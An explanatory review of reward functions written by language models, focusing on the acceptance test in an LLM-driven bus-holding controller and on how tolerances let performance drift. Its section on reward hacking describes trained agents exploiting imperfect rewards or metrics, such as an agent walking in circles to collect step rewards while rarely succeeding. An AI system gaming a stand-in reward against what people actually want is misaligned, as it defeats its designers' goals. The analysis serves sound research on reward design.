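# Reward functions designed by language models: acceptance thresholds in iterative refinement and how they fail

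## How a language model designs a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. After each action, a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, and training pushes the program towards behaviour that collects a high total. People have mostly written reward functions by hand, which is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% thought the results sub-optimal.

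Since 2023, a growing number of systems have used a large language model to design reward functions. The model writes a reward function, receives a report on how the program trained on it performed, and writes a revision. A revision can easily be worse than the version it replaces, so some systems add an acceptance test, which keeps a revision only if the program trained on it scores no more than a set tolerance below an earlier result.

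### Basic terms, with buses

Buses on a busy line tend to bunch. A bus that runs slightly late has more passengers to board at each stop, so it falls further behind, while the bus after it has fewer to board and catches up. One remedy is to hold the early bus at a stop until the gap recovers, but this delays everyone on board, so the controller has to weigh even spacing against delay. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Generic Bus Holding Control Strategies*, Yu, Wang and Ma (2024) trained such a controller in simulation.

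In their set-up each bus stop is an *agent*, the thing that makes decisions. Once a bus has finished boarding, the agent observes the *state*: the distances to the buses ahead and behind, the number of passengers on board, and how long the bus has already waited. It then takes an *action*, which is either to hold the bus for five more seconds or to let it go, with a limit of 90 seconds. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Here it is a neural network that all the stops share. Each decision earns a *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later ones counting for less:

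return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Yu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, so a reward twenty decisions away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The operator wants passengers to spend less time travelling, so the obvious reward is based on travel time. This reward is *sparse*, because a passenger's travel time is known only when that passenger gets off, well after the holding decision that affected it, and a stop where nobody boards or alights produces no signal. A *dense* reward gives feedback at every decision, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever the gaps in front of and behind a bus become more equal.

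Yu and colleagues trained agents on a dense reward and a sparse one in a simulated loop of six buses and eight stops, and tested each over 30 random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws in a run). With no holding, the average trip took 1,607 seconds. The dense reward, which never mentioned travel time, reduced this to 1,395 seconds. The sparse reward, which stated the operator's goal directly, increased it to 2,353 seconds, the worst result of any controller in the comparison, because that agent held buses for an average of 89.7 seconds, practically the limit every time.

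### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues take their formal statement of the problem from earlier work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. Let M be an environment without a reward: its states, its actions, and the rules by which one state leads to another. Let 𝓡 be a space of candidate reward functions, and let A be a training algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, A_M(R). Finally, let F be a metric that gives any policy a single score. The problem is to find the R in 𝓡 that maximises

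E[ F( A_M(R) ) ]

where E is the average over the randomness in training and testing. When a language model does the designing, R is a program, and the model also gets a description of the task in words.

For the buses, M is the simulator and 𝓡 contains every function that code can compute from the available inputs. A is 70 simulated episodes of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action. F is negative average travel time, so higher is better.

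F applies only to policies, so the designer has to train an agent on a reward function to find out how good the function is. A single training run gives only one noisy sample of the average in the formula.

### Reward, metric and true objective

The reward function, the performance metric and the true objective are easy to confuse. The *reward function* supplies the numbers the agent trains on. The *performance metric* F scores the finished policy, usually over whole test runs. The *true objective* is what the people who commissioned the system want, and F may capture only part of it.

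*Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which the reward and the metric clearly differ. A four-legged robot must run forward. The hand-written reward, computed at every instant, is a weighted sum of forward speed and balance, minus penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The main metric is the share of 100 test runs in which the robot holds at least two metres per second after a short acceleration phase, stays within two metres of its line and does not fall. A robot that runs fast but slightly crooked could collect plenty of reward and still fail every test by straying too far from its line.

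The gap between the metric and the objective is harder to see because nothing in the system measures it. In a second bus simulation, based on two real lines in Beijing, Yu and colleagues found that if no bus was ever held, 12% of passengers had not completed their trips by the end of the four simulated hours, compared with 1% under their best controller. A passenger who never gets off has no travel time and so is presumably left out of the average, though a transport authority would care a good deal about those passengers.

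Ma and colleagues found the same gap when they asked 20 people to compare two simulated humanoids, one trained on the reward function that had scored best on the metric and one trained on rewards revised with a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second, which ran a bit slower but had a visibly safer and more stable gait. Some tasks have no usable metric. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a racing agent that wins while behaving like a good sport, and they point out that a metric for this could be as hard to write as the reward.

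### The loop, and Eureka

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle: generate reward functions, check the code, train, evaluate, select, and revise. Later work usually starts from Eureka, a system Ma and colleagues built in 2023.

At the start of a round, the designer model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) receives the task description and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 candidate reward functions, each independently of the others. The prompt specifies that the code should report each component of the reward and the total.

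Some candidate reward functions crash. Eureka deals with this mainly by sampling 16 candidates per round. If 70% of candidates failed to run, all 16 would fail in only about one round in 300. Ma and colleagues got at least one working function in the first round on every task. Other systems test each candidate on sample inputs and send any error message back to the model for a rewrite.

Each working candidate then gets its own training run, the step that takes the most compute, and the trained policy is scored on F. Eureka's selection is greedy, meaning that it keeps only the best-scoring candidate from each round. Candidates in the same round can perform very differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reproduces one Eureka round for a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight candidates passed the code check, but the best led to 89% success and the worst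 to 0%.

To guide the revision, Eureka compiles a "reward reflection", a text summary that lists the value of each reward component, and of F, at intervals during training. From a score alone, the designer model could learn that a reward function did badly, but not which part was at fault. When Ma and colleagues cut the summary down to the metric values, the average normalised score on one of their two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%. After reading the summary, the model writes 16 variations on the winning reward function and the cycle repeats. With five rounds per search and five independent searches, one task can take up to 400 training runs. Song and colleagues' loop uses fewer training runs because it revises one reward function at a time and stops when the success rate passes 95% or after five revisions.

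On 29 simulated robot tasks, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. They also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which they describe as a first. The 83% seems to include ties, since it equals 24 of the 29 tasks, and their breakdown shows Eureka matching or beating the experts on 24. The same metric, F, was used both to choose the rewards and to grade them, so the result doesn't show whether Eureka's rewards also did better on the true objective. The training settings suited the human-written rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage.

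Later systems maintain populations or search trees of reward functions, or replace F with a model that judges video of the trained agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 14 methods, most of them successors to Eureka.

### Reward hacking, and revisions that backfire

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the term *reward hacking* for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call the two reward functions *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the stand-in and the other scores higher on the true reward.

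Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, though the owner would value the second outcome twice as highly. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, but this depends on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Once the agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof shows that hacking is possible, but a given training run may not find the bad policy.

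A reward function that looks harmless with a small network or a short training run may cause problems with a larger network or a longer run. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often reached a higher stand-in reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones, and that their behaviour sometimes changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

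When a system has a metric separate from its reward function, an agent can exploit either one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward function, designed by a language model, that gave 0.02 for every step forward in a task about finding a key and opening a door. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and succeeded about 5% of the time. The success rate reveals this failure, but if the agent exploits the metric, its score rises and the refinement loop counts the result as progress.

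A revision can also make a reward function worse because the terms interact, so even a sensible addition can do harm. When Yu and colleagues added a penalty for holding buses to the dense bus reward, average travel time rose from 1,395 to 1,562 seconds. The penalty seemed sensible because holding a bus delays the people on board, but Yu and colleagues think the agent learned to avoid it by holding too rarely. Experts wrote that reward, and a language model that adds a term in response to feedback can make the same mistake.

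Results can get worse from one round to the next even when each round picks the best of many candidates. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a newer language model. On a catching task for robot hands, its results fell sharply after a strong first round, even though each round's figure was the best of 16. Eureka returns the best reward function from the whole search, so a bad round does not replace a better earlier result in the final output. But each new round builds on the winner of the previous round, which may be worse than one found earlier. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to rewriting the whole function each time, which loses components that were working.

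Revisions also do not converge on a correct reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward function and the one supplied with the benchmark, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in one of the 40 method-task combinations and grew in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward function barely predicted the score, so a growing distance is not a failure in itself, but it removes one reason to trust a later version over an earlier one.

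A system that trains one revision at a time is even more vulnerable to a bad revision, because it has no other candidates from the same round to choose among and can judge each revision only against its own earlier scores. Yu and colleagues designed their bus controller's reward this way. They acknowledge that a modified reward function is not guaranteed to perform better, and their system tests each one before building on it.

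## The acceptance test, step by step

Yu and colleagues' bus-holding system has the clearest published example of an acceptance test for reward functions. They added the test because a language model sometimes misinterprets its instructions, and one bad revision can then make the rest of the search fail.

### Four modules

The system has four modules, and each one is a prompt to the same language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments.

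The *initializer* writes the first reward function. Its prompt describes in words the task, the simulator, the agent's actions and the numbers the agent observes, whereas Eureka supplies the environment's source code. The model must return Python code that starts with comments explaining the model's reasoning and leaves no parameters for a person to tune.

The *analyzer* reads the total reward from each training episode, the agent's last 50 decisions in the test and the final test scores, then suggests improvements but never writes code. The *modifier* turns those suggestions into a new reward function, either by revising the old one or by discarding it and writing a completely different one. In one round that Yu and colleagues print, the analyzer recommended penalising large variations in the gaps between buses. The modifier added a penalty for steps that made the gaps more uneven and a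 bonus for steps that made them more even.

The *refiner* runs only after a rejection. It goes back to the last accepted reward function and tries to improve it again, with the rejected version and its test scores in the prompt as an example to avoid.

### The algorithm

In simplified notation, with R for a reward function and T for the average travel time of the agent trained on it, the procedure is:

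```
1  write R[0]; train and test an agent; get suggestions
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      modifier writes R[i] from R[i-1] and the suggestions
4      train and test an agent on R[i], giving T[i]
5      while T[i] > limit(T[i-1]):
6          refiner writes a new R[i], starting from R[i-1]
7          train and test an agent on it, giving a new T[i]
8      get suggestions for improving R[i]
9  return R[N] and its agent
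```

In line 1, the first reward function does not have to pass a test, so its travel time becomes the first reference result. If that travel time is poor, the first comparison is easier to pass.

Lines 3 and 4 produce a revision and evaluate it. Every training run starts with a newly initialized neural network, so earlier agents can influence the new one only through the reward function. A good score therefore reflects the reward function and the luck of the run.

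Line 5, the acceptance test, compares the new travel time with a limit computed from the last accepted time. If the new time is at or below the limit, the program skips lines 6 and 7. Otherwise the refiner writes a replacement, the system trains and tests another agent, and the program returns to line 5 to check the result against the same limit.

Once a version passes, line 8 sends its results to the analyzer and the next round begins. Line 9 returns the reward function from the final round.

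### The criterion

Yu and colleagues give two ways to compute the limit:

limit = s₁ × previous score

limit = previous score + s₂

For a score like travel time, where lower is better, the slack parameter s₁ should be slightly above 1 and the slack parameter s₂ slightly above 0. The experiments used the multiplying form with s₁ = 1.10 on average travel time, so a new controller passes if its passengers take at most 10% longer on average than under the last accepted one.

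Suppose the last accepted controller averaged 1,400 seconds. The limit is then 1.10 × 1,400 = 1,540 seconds. A revision that averages 1,520 seconds passes, although the average trip is now two minutes longer. (With the adding form and s₂ = 100, the limit would be 1,500 seconds and the same revision would fail.) The accepted 1,520 seconds becomes the new reference and raises the next limit to 1,672 seconds, so small losses can build up over several rounds.

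Suppose the next revision averages 1,700 seconds. That exceeds the 1,672-second limit, so the system rejects it and the refiner starts again from the version that averaged 1,520. If its next attempt averages 1,460 seconds, it passes and the limit for the following round becomes 1,606.

A ten per cent tolerance is large compared with what a bus controller can achieve. In the single-line simulation, the average trip took 1,607 seconds with no holding and 1,343 seconds under the best controller, a gain of 264 seconds. Ten per cent of 1,343 is 134 seconds, so one accepted revision could lose about half of that gain.

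The two forms also behave differently on other metrics. The multiplying form allows a bigger loss when the previous score was bad, since 10% of a long travel time is more seconds than 10% of a short one. It also goes wrong if scores can be negative. If higher is better and the previous score is −1,400, a limit set at 90% of that score is −1,260, which requires an improvement where the designer meant to allow a loss. The adding form avoids this, but someone has to choose s₂ in the units of each new task.

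### Features of the loop that matter later

N limits the number of accepted versions but not the number of attempts, so a search with N = 10 could need eleven training runs or several hundred. Each retry is also another chance for a mediocre reward function to pass on a lucky score.

The test always compares each new version with the last accepted one. If round three produced an excellent controller and round four produced a worse one that was still within the tolerance, round five only has to match round four.

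The algorithm outputs the last accepted reward function, which may not be the best one, because it doesn't store the best result so far. Storing it would take only a line or two of code, and Eureka already does this. The written description of the workflow is stricter, with the refiner working "until a better test performance is obtained", whereas the algorithm's loop stops as soon as the score falls within the tolerance.

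The acceptance test measures only travel time, so a pass also shows very little about the code itself. Yu and colleagues print the final reward function from their search on two Beijing bus lines. It worked well, but it sets the ideal gap between buses at 1,650 metres, which a comment calls an example value to be set for the specific system. The prompt had forbidden parameters that need tuning. Another comment describes the penalty for holding as non-linear. The code squares the increase in holding time over one action, but an action always lasts five seconds, so the penalty for continuing to hold is always 25, or 37.5 once a bus has waited more than a minute.

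### Results on the single line

The main experiment used the simulated loop of six buses and eight stops. Yu and colleagues ran the search for ten rounds and trained each agent for 70 episodes of four simulated hours each. They report one cold-start search, in which GPT-4 wrote the first reward function, and one warm-start search, which began with the experts' dense reward. They then tested the final controllers on 30 random seeds.

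| Controller | Average travel time (s) | Average waiting time (s) | Average holding time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed reward, warm start | 1,343 ± 31 | 221 | 12.1 |
| Feedback rule | 1,349 ± 33 | 223 | 12.3 |
| Designed reward, cold start | 1,374 ± 53 | 229 | 15.4 |
| Model-based control | 1,377 ± 113 | 243 | 12.3 |
| Expert dense reward | 1,395 ± 71 | 252 | 14.0 |
| Expert dense reward with holding penalty | 1,562 ± 238 | 400 | 8.5 |
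| No holding | 1,607 ± 84 | 441 | 0 |
| Robust optimisation | 1,759 ± 64 | 440 | 36.9 |
| Stochastic optimisation | 1,805 ± 91 | 503 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4 choosing each action itself | 1,900 ± 101 | 637 | 13.9 |
| Expert sparse reward | 2,353 ± 97 | 804 | 89.7 |

The warm-start search started from the expert reward function and improved on it by 52 seconds, well beyond what variation between seeds would explain. The cold-start search beat the same expert reward by 22 seconds, but with standard deviations of 53 and 71 seconds, 30 seeds are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

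The feedback rule involves no learning. It holds a bus whenever the gap behind is larger than the gap in front, until the gaps even out or the hold reaches the 90-second limit. The warm-start controller beat the rule by only 6 seconds, which is within the noise, and the cold-start controller was 24 seconds slower than the rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does well in such a simple system.

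The designed rewards did better on more realistic networks. On the two Beijing lines, the average trip took 1,443 seconds under the designed reward, 1,465 under the feedback rule and 1,490 with no holding. The lead over the feedback rule is about 1.5%, but it is clear across the 30 seeds. A 10% tolerance would be far too loose to preserve this lead, since even a controller that never held a bus would pass. The same reward function also beat the feedback rule on 27 of 30 randomly generated networks, although two rows in Yu and colleagues' table of results are identical.

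All these results concern the finished reward functions. They show that a search with an acceptance test can produce a good reward function, but they don't show how much the test contributed. Measuring that requires comparing searches with and without the test.

### How often the test rejected a revision

Yu and colleagues repeated the cold-start search with five language models and counted the reward functions each one wrote. A search that runs ten rounds without a rejection needs eleven functions, the initial one and ten revisions.

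| Language model | Reward functions written | With syntax errors | Final average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 | 0 | 1,336 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0 | 1,359 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 0 | 1,373 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 7 | 1,376 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 22 | 4 | 1,659 |

GPT-4 therefore had only three or four rejections in its whole search, depending on whether the count includes the initial function. GPT-4o wrote 38 working reward functions, so it needed 2,660 training episodes, compared with 980 for GPT-4. The extra attempts got it through ten rounds, but its final controller was slower than GPT-4's.

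The algorithm's retry loop has no cap. In the tenth round, none of Claude Opus's reward functions passed "within a reasonable number of explorations", and Yu and colleagues report only nine rounds for it. As written, the algorithm would have kept retrying indefinitely, so someone evidently decided when to stop. Someone also had to choose to fall back on the ninth-round version, because the algorithm has no rule for doing so.

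Gemini 1.0 Pro finished all ten rounds with a controller that never held a bus, so completing the search does not guarantee a useful result.

### Comparison with other refinement methods

Yu and colleagues compared their system with three others that lack the refiner. The "filter" method has the language model write several reward functions per round and picks the best performer. The "tips" method adds lessons from earlier failures to the modifier's prompt. The "critic" method uses a separate prompt to have a language model review and adjust each new reward function.

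| Method | Average travel time (s) | Average waiting time (s) | Average holding time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refiner | 1,335.91 | 218.27 | 13.55 |
| Critic | 1,414.95 | 230.49 | 34.87 |
| Tips | 1,780.02 | 579.39 | 8.10 |
| Filter | 2,190.19 | 683.09 | 89.42 |

The refiner achieved the best travel time, 5.6% better than the critic's, but the critic kept the gaps between buses more even. Performance under the other three methods varied widely from round to round.

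The filter result is suspicious. Its figures match, on every measure and to the second decimal place, the single-run figures for the expert sparse reward in an earlier version of the paper. Most likely, both agents had learned to hold every bus for almost the full 90 seconds, since identical behaviour in the same simulated morning would give identical scores. If so, the filter search collapsed, and its result is weak evidence of how well picking the best of several candidates works. Eureka selects in the same way and did well. The table also gives no training-run counts, so it is unclear whether the four methods had equal training budgets.

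### What happened without the refiner

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Yu and colleagues removed the refiner and accepted every revision. The final controller averaged 1,511.76 seconds, 13.2% more than the 1,335.91 seconds for the full system with a cold start. They report an increase of 13.56%, which uses the warm-start result as the baseline, but the search without the refiner also started cold. Average holding time rose from 13.55 to 35.36 seconds, so the last reward function had taught the agent to hold buses far too long. Even the experts' dense reward did better on the same test, with an average of 1,443.77 seconds.

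The acceptance test was not enough to produce a good result, however. When Yu and colleagues kept the test and the refiner but removed the analyzer, passing the raw results straight to the modules that write code, the final controller averaged 1,543.91 seconds, the worst result in the ablation study.

The full system rejects bad revisions, but it also writes a few more reward functions than the version without the refiner, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same number of training runs and have the one without the test return its best result.

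The larger problem is that the ablation, the method comparison and the comparison of language models all rest on a single test seed, number 70. On that seed, the cold-start controller beat the expert dense reward by 108 seconds, but over 30 seeds its lead was only 22 seconds, so using one seed shifted the result by 86 seconds. The refiner's 79-second lead over the critic is smaller than that shift and could easily be luck. The 176-second gap between the searches with and without the refiner is about twice the shift, so it probably reflects a real difference between those two controllers. But each controller came from one search, and a second search without the refiner might have produced a much better or much worse reward function.

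The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the choice of model can greatly affect performance. When Liu and colleagues replaced a 2026 model with GPT-4o in their reward-design system, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its previous level. A current model would probably make fewer of the gross errors that this test is good at catching. The test would then have fewer revisions to reject, and more of the remaining differences between revisions would fall within a 10% tolerance.

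### Later systems with an acceptance test

Few later reward-design systems use a test of exactly this form. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest, in a pipeline tried on standard benchmark tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. The pipeline compares each refined reward function with its previous version and repeats the refinement until the result is good enough. The paper states no tolerance and no cap on the retries. Its experiments measure the benefit of feedback from a model that watches video of the agent, but not the separate effect of the comparison step.

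Liu and colleagues use an explicit tolerance. Their system builds each reward function from a stored pool of components, and every round it trains agents on three variants of the pool. It discards any variant that scores more than 0.1 below the best result so far. If all three fail, it goes back to the previous pool and starts the next round. Failed rounds count toward the limit of nine, so the search always ends. The system outputs the best reward function it has found.

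A margin of 0.1 can be much looser on some tasks than on others. On one task where a four-legged robot runs, final scores are around 12, so a drop of 0.1 is less than 1%. On another, all the methods score between −0.0057 and −0.0073, so the margin would let almost anything through if it applies to raw scores. Liu and colleagues credit their system's steady progress to the return to the previous pool, but the evidence is indirect because none of their ablations removes that step alone.

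A cap on retries needs a sensible fallback for when the last one fails. Wang and colleagues allow a fixed number of rounds and stop early once the agent reaches a set success rate, without comparing against earlier versions. After each failed round, the language model writes another reward function, so if the last round fails, the system starts full training on a function it has never tried, even in a short run.

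Other systems adopt a new reward function only if it beats the current one. The two methods proposed in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follow this rule. The study tested 30 design choices separately and found that four clearly helped, but this rule was not among them. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) revises the reward while training teams of agents to collect food together. At set points it copies the current agents, briefly trains some copies with a proposed change and one without, and adopts a change only if the copy trained with it outperforms the one trained without it. This comparison is fairer than the bus system's because all the copies start from the same agents and the reference result comes from a new run.

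Acceptance tests with a tolerance also appear outside reward design. *ReForge* (2026) uses a language model to revise algorithms that choose video quality for streaming. It rejects a revision if the score on any earlier network falls more than a set amount below the best score achieved on that network. It runs this check on a different seed from the one that supplied the data for the revision.

The right size for the tolerance is still an open question. Yu and colleagues suggest tightening it as the search goes on but report no experiment on this. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) describes a method for accepting or rejecting updates to a language model during reinforcement learning that starts with a generous tolerance and gradually reduces it. Rules that required an improvement from the start rejected many useful early updates, and the strictest setting rejected nearly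 every update after about 280 steps.

*TAME* (2026) found the opposite problem in a system that edits prompts for a language model. When the system accepted edits without requiring a minimum gain, the average test score fell noticeably below an earlier level in 7 of 10 runs. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error (a measure of the noise in the score) prevented this in all 10 runs and barely reduced final performance. Requiring two standard errors cut the average gain from 0.037 to 0.013, and 2 of the 10 runs accepted no edits.

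## What the new score is compared with

The tolerance limits how much worse a single revision can be than the reference result, but how much a search can lose in total depends on which reference it uses. Yu and colleagues' bus system compares each revision with the previous accepted version, while Liu and colleagues' MLREF compares it with the best score so far. Another option is a fixed baseline, such as the score under a hand-written reward function or with no control.

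### How far performance can fall

Let T be a score where lower is better, such as travel time, and let s be 1 plus the tolerance, so a 10% tolerance gives s = 1.10.

When the reference is the previous accepted version, each new score can be up to s times the last one, so the permitted losses multiply. After n rounds:

T[n] ≤ sⁿ × T[0]

Over ten rounds with a 10% tolerance, the factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. A decline like this, made up of steps that each pass the test, is called *drift*. A tolerance in fixed units also allows drift, by up to n times the tolerance over n rounds, and neither kind of tolerance limits the total drift as rounds are added.

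When the reference is the best score so far, B, the limit is:

T[n] ≤ s × B

B can fall but never rise, so no accepted version can be more than one tolerance worse than the best so far, however many rounds the search runs.

A fixed baseline also sets a ceiling at s times the baseline score. This ceiling doesn't change as the search improves, so the test doesn't protect gains beyond the baseline.

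The bus results show how much this matters. Suppose a search reaches an average travel time of 1,343 seconds, the best in Yu and colleagues' single-line experiment, and every later revision is as bad as a 10% tolerance allows.

| Reference result | Worst permitted time after one round (s) | After two rounds (s) | After ten rounds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous accepted version | 1,478 | 1,625 | 3,484 |
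| Best so far | 1,478 | 1,478 | 1,478 |
| Fixed baseline: no holding (1,607 s) | 1,768 | 1,768 | 1,768 |

If each new version is compared with the previous one, two permitted steps can make the controller worse than no control. By the sixth step, the limit exceeds 2,353 seconds, the result of the worst controller in the comparison.

The rule permits this worst case, but nobody observed it. In Yu and colleagues' main searches, travel time improved over the rounds and then levelled off. Serious drift would require a run of slightly worse revisions from a language model asked to improve them. Any improvement along the way would lower the limit again.

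Even a tolerance of 2% a round permits a score of 1,637 seconds by the tenth round, which is still worse than no holding. To rule that out over ten rounds, the tolerance would have to be below about 1.8%, or 24 seconds. That is less than the standard deviation of the best controller's own score across seeds, which was 31 seconds.

### Shrinking the tolerance

Yu and colleagues' suggestion of tightening the tolerance as the search goes on would put a ceiling on drift, provided the tolerance shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, the worst case is:

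1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The product stays at about 1.21 however long the search runs, because the tolerances add up to only 20%. With a slower schedule of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the round number), the product reaches 1.33 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

For the buses, a factor of 1.21 is still too loose if the best controller appears at the start. The permitted time would exceed the no-holding result in the fourth round and end at about 1,630 seconds. But if the best controller appears in round four, the remaining tolerances add up to only about 1.25%, and the worst permitted result is 1,360 seconds. A shrinking tolerance therefore protects late gains well, but early ones much less.

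By round ten, the tolerance has shrunk to about 0.02%, or a quarter of a second of travel time, so a new reward function must in effect score no worse than the one it is compared with. If the system allows unlimited retries, passing this test could take many training runs.

### Why allow any loss

The simplest way to prevent drift is to accept only revisions that are at least as good as the reference. But the search can then get stuck at a version that no single revision improves, even though two revisions together would.

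Reward functions can plausibly have this problem because their terms interact. Adding a holding penalty to the experts' dense bus reward made the average trip 12% longer. Yet the designed reward function that did best on the two Beijing lines also penalises holding, as one of five components, only two of which directly reward even gaps. A term that does harm alone may be useful once other terms balance it, and a strict test would throw it out before the search could add them. (A 10% tolerance would have rejected this particular penalty too.)

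Researchers in optimisation faced the same problem decades ago. Local search, which makes small changes to a solution and keeps only those that do no harm, often stops at a mediocre solution. Simulated annealing gets around this by accepting some worse solutions at random. Dueck and Scheuer (1990), in *Threshold accepting*, replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, and Dueck (1993), in *New optimization heuristics*, proposed a variant called record-to-record travel. *Deterministic Annealing*, a short reference page on both methods, describes how they decide whether to accept a new solution. If f is the cost to be minimised and θ a number that the user sets, the rules are:

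threshold accepting: f(new) ≤ f(current) + θ

record-to-record travel: f(new) ≤ θ × f(record)

The record is the best solution found so far, and θ in the second formula is slightly above 1. (The page's formula uses the current solution instead of the record, which is evidently a slip given its definition.) The bus system's test is a form of threshold accepting, and MLREF's is close to record-to-record travel. Schumann points out in *TAopt*, a manual page for one implementation, that threshold accepting becomes plain local search when θ is zero.

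The two rules differ in how much worse performance can get before it improves. Suppose the only way from a 1,343-second controller to a 1,300-second one is through versions that score 1,460 and then 1,590. With a 10% tolerance against the previous version, every step passes. With the same tolerance against the best score so far, the search accepts 1,460 but rejects 1,590, so it never reaches 1,300. A designer who wants the search to be fully free to get through such temporary losses has to accept some risk of drift, because comparing with the previous version allows both.

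The success of threshold accepting is only weak evidence for tolerances in reward design. An algorithm that shortens a delivery route can calculate each route's length exactly and try a vast number of changes, so it has plenty of time to recover after accepting worse routes. A reward search may have ten rounds, each with a full training run and a noisy score, and it can easily end before it recovers. This is a real danger for the bus system because it returns its last accepted version, even if an earlier one was better.

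Theory gives little help with choosing the tolerance. *On the Convergence of "Threshold Accepting"* (Althöfer and Koschnick, 1991) proves convergence results for the method, but the proofs are not constructive, so they don't supply a threshold schedule. *Old Bachelor Acceptance* questions whether thresholds should shrink steadily. Its method, designed for searches with a time limit, can raise or lower the threshold as the search proceeds. The threshold can become negative, which means a new solution has to be better by a minimum amount. In tests on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities), this method could beat earlier ones when time was short. Nobody seems to have tried it on reward functions.

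### Drift in drug trials

Medicine has a related problem. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a *non-inferiority trial*, the new drug passes if researchers can be reasonably certain that it is worse by no more than a set margin. It may then become the standard for the next trial, so losses can build up over a series of trials. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard, each tested only against the one before.

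*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of eleven trials to find out how often bio-creep would happen, with 1,000 chains for each combination of assumptions. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's benefit over placebo, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty.

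Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. In most settings, an ineffective drug was approved in fewer than 1% of chains, and the highest rate was 6%. The rate rose to as much as 16.3% when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from one trial to the next, and to as much as 48% when the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about the approved drug's effect.

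Reward design has no obvious counterpart to the changing patient population, the main cause of bio-creep in the simulated chains of drug trials, because the simulator stays the same from round to round. But the bus system's test treats each travel time as exact, which resembles the statistical mistake behind the 48%. The test also has no equivalent of the placebo, so a bus controller can pass without being any better than no control, whereas every simulated drug had to show a benefit over placebo through the chain of earlier trials.

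Passing a real trial is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In their middle scenario, 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the existing one, and an average of 52% of those that passed were worse. When they assumed that only half of new treatments were worse, 36% of those that passed were worse. The margins removed some inferior treatments, but the quality of the treatments that passed depended heavily on the quality of those tested. The same should hold for a designer model's revisions.

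The remedies for bio-creep apply fairly well to reward search. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data, which amounts to adding a fixed baseline. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain of comparisons by testing all the candidate treatment lengths in a single trial. A reward search could similarly end by retesting all its accepted versions on the same seeds.

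The rule about keeping a share of the benefit is perhaps the most useful idea for reward design. The bus system's tolerance is 10% of the whole travel time, most of which no controller can remove. If the tolerance were instead 10% of the gain over no holding, the next version after the best controller, which gains 264 seconds, could lose only 26. After ten versions that each lost the maximum allowed, 35% of the gain would remain and the average trip would take 1,515 seconds, compared with 3,484 under the existing rule. Repeated losses could still shrink the gain, but no accepted score could be worse than the no-holding baseline.

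### The best so far as the reference: MLREF

When every variant in a round misses the 0.1 margin, Liu and colleagues' system rolls back to an earlier pool of components. The paper calls this the previous pool, but its prompts to the language model call it the best one. The previous pool may not be the best, because a pool can pass with a score slightly below the record.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which uses tree search to explore reward functions. All three methods used about 80 short training runs per task. Liu and colleagues then trained new agents for longer on each final reward function, with five seeds.

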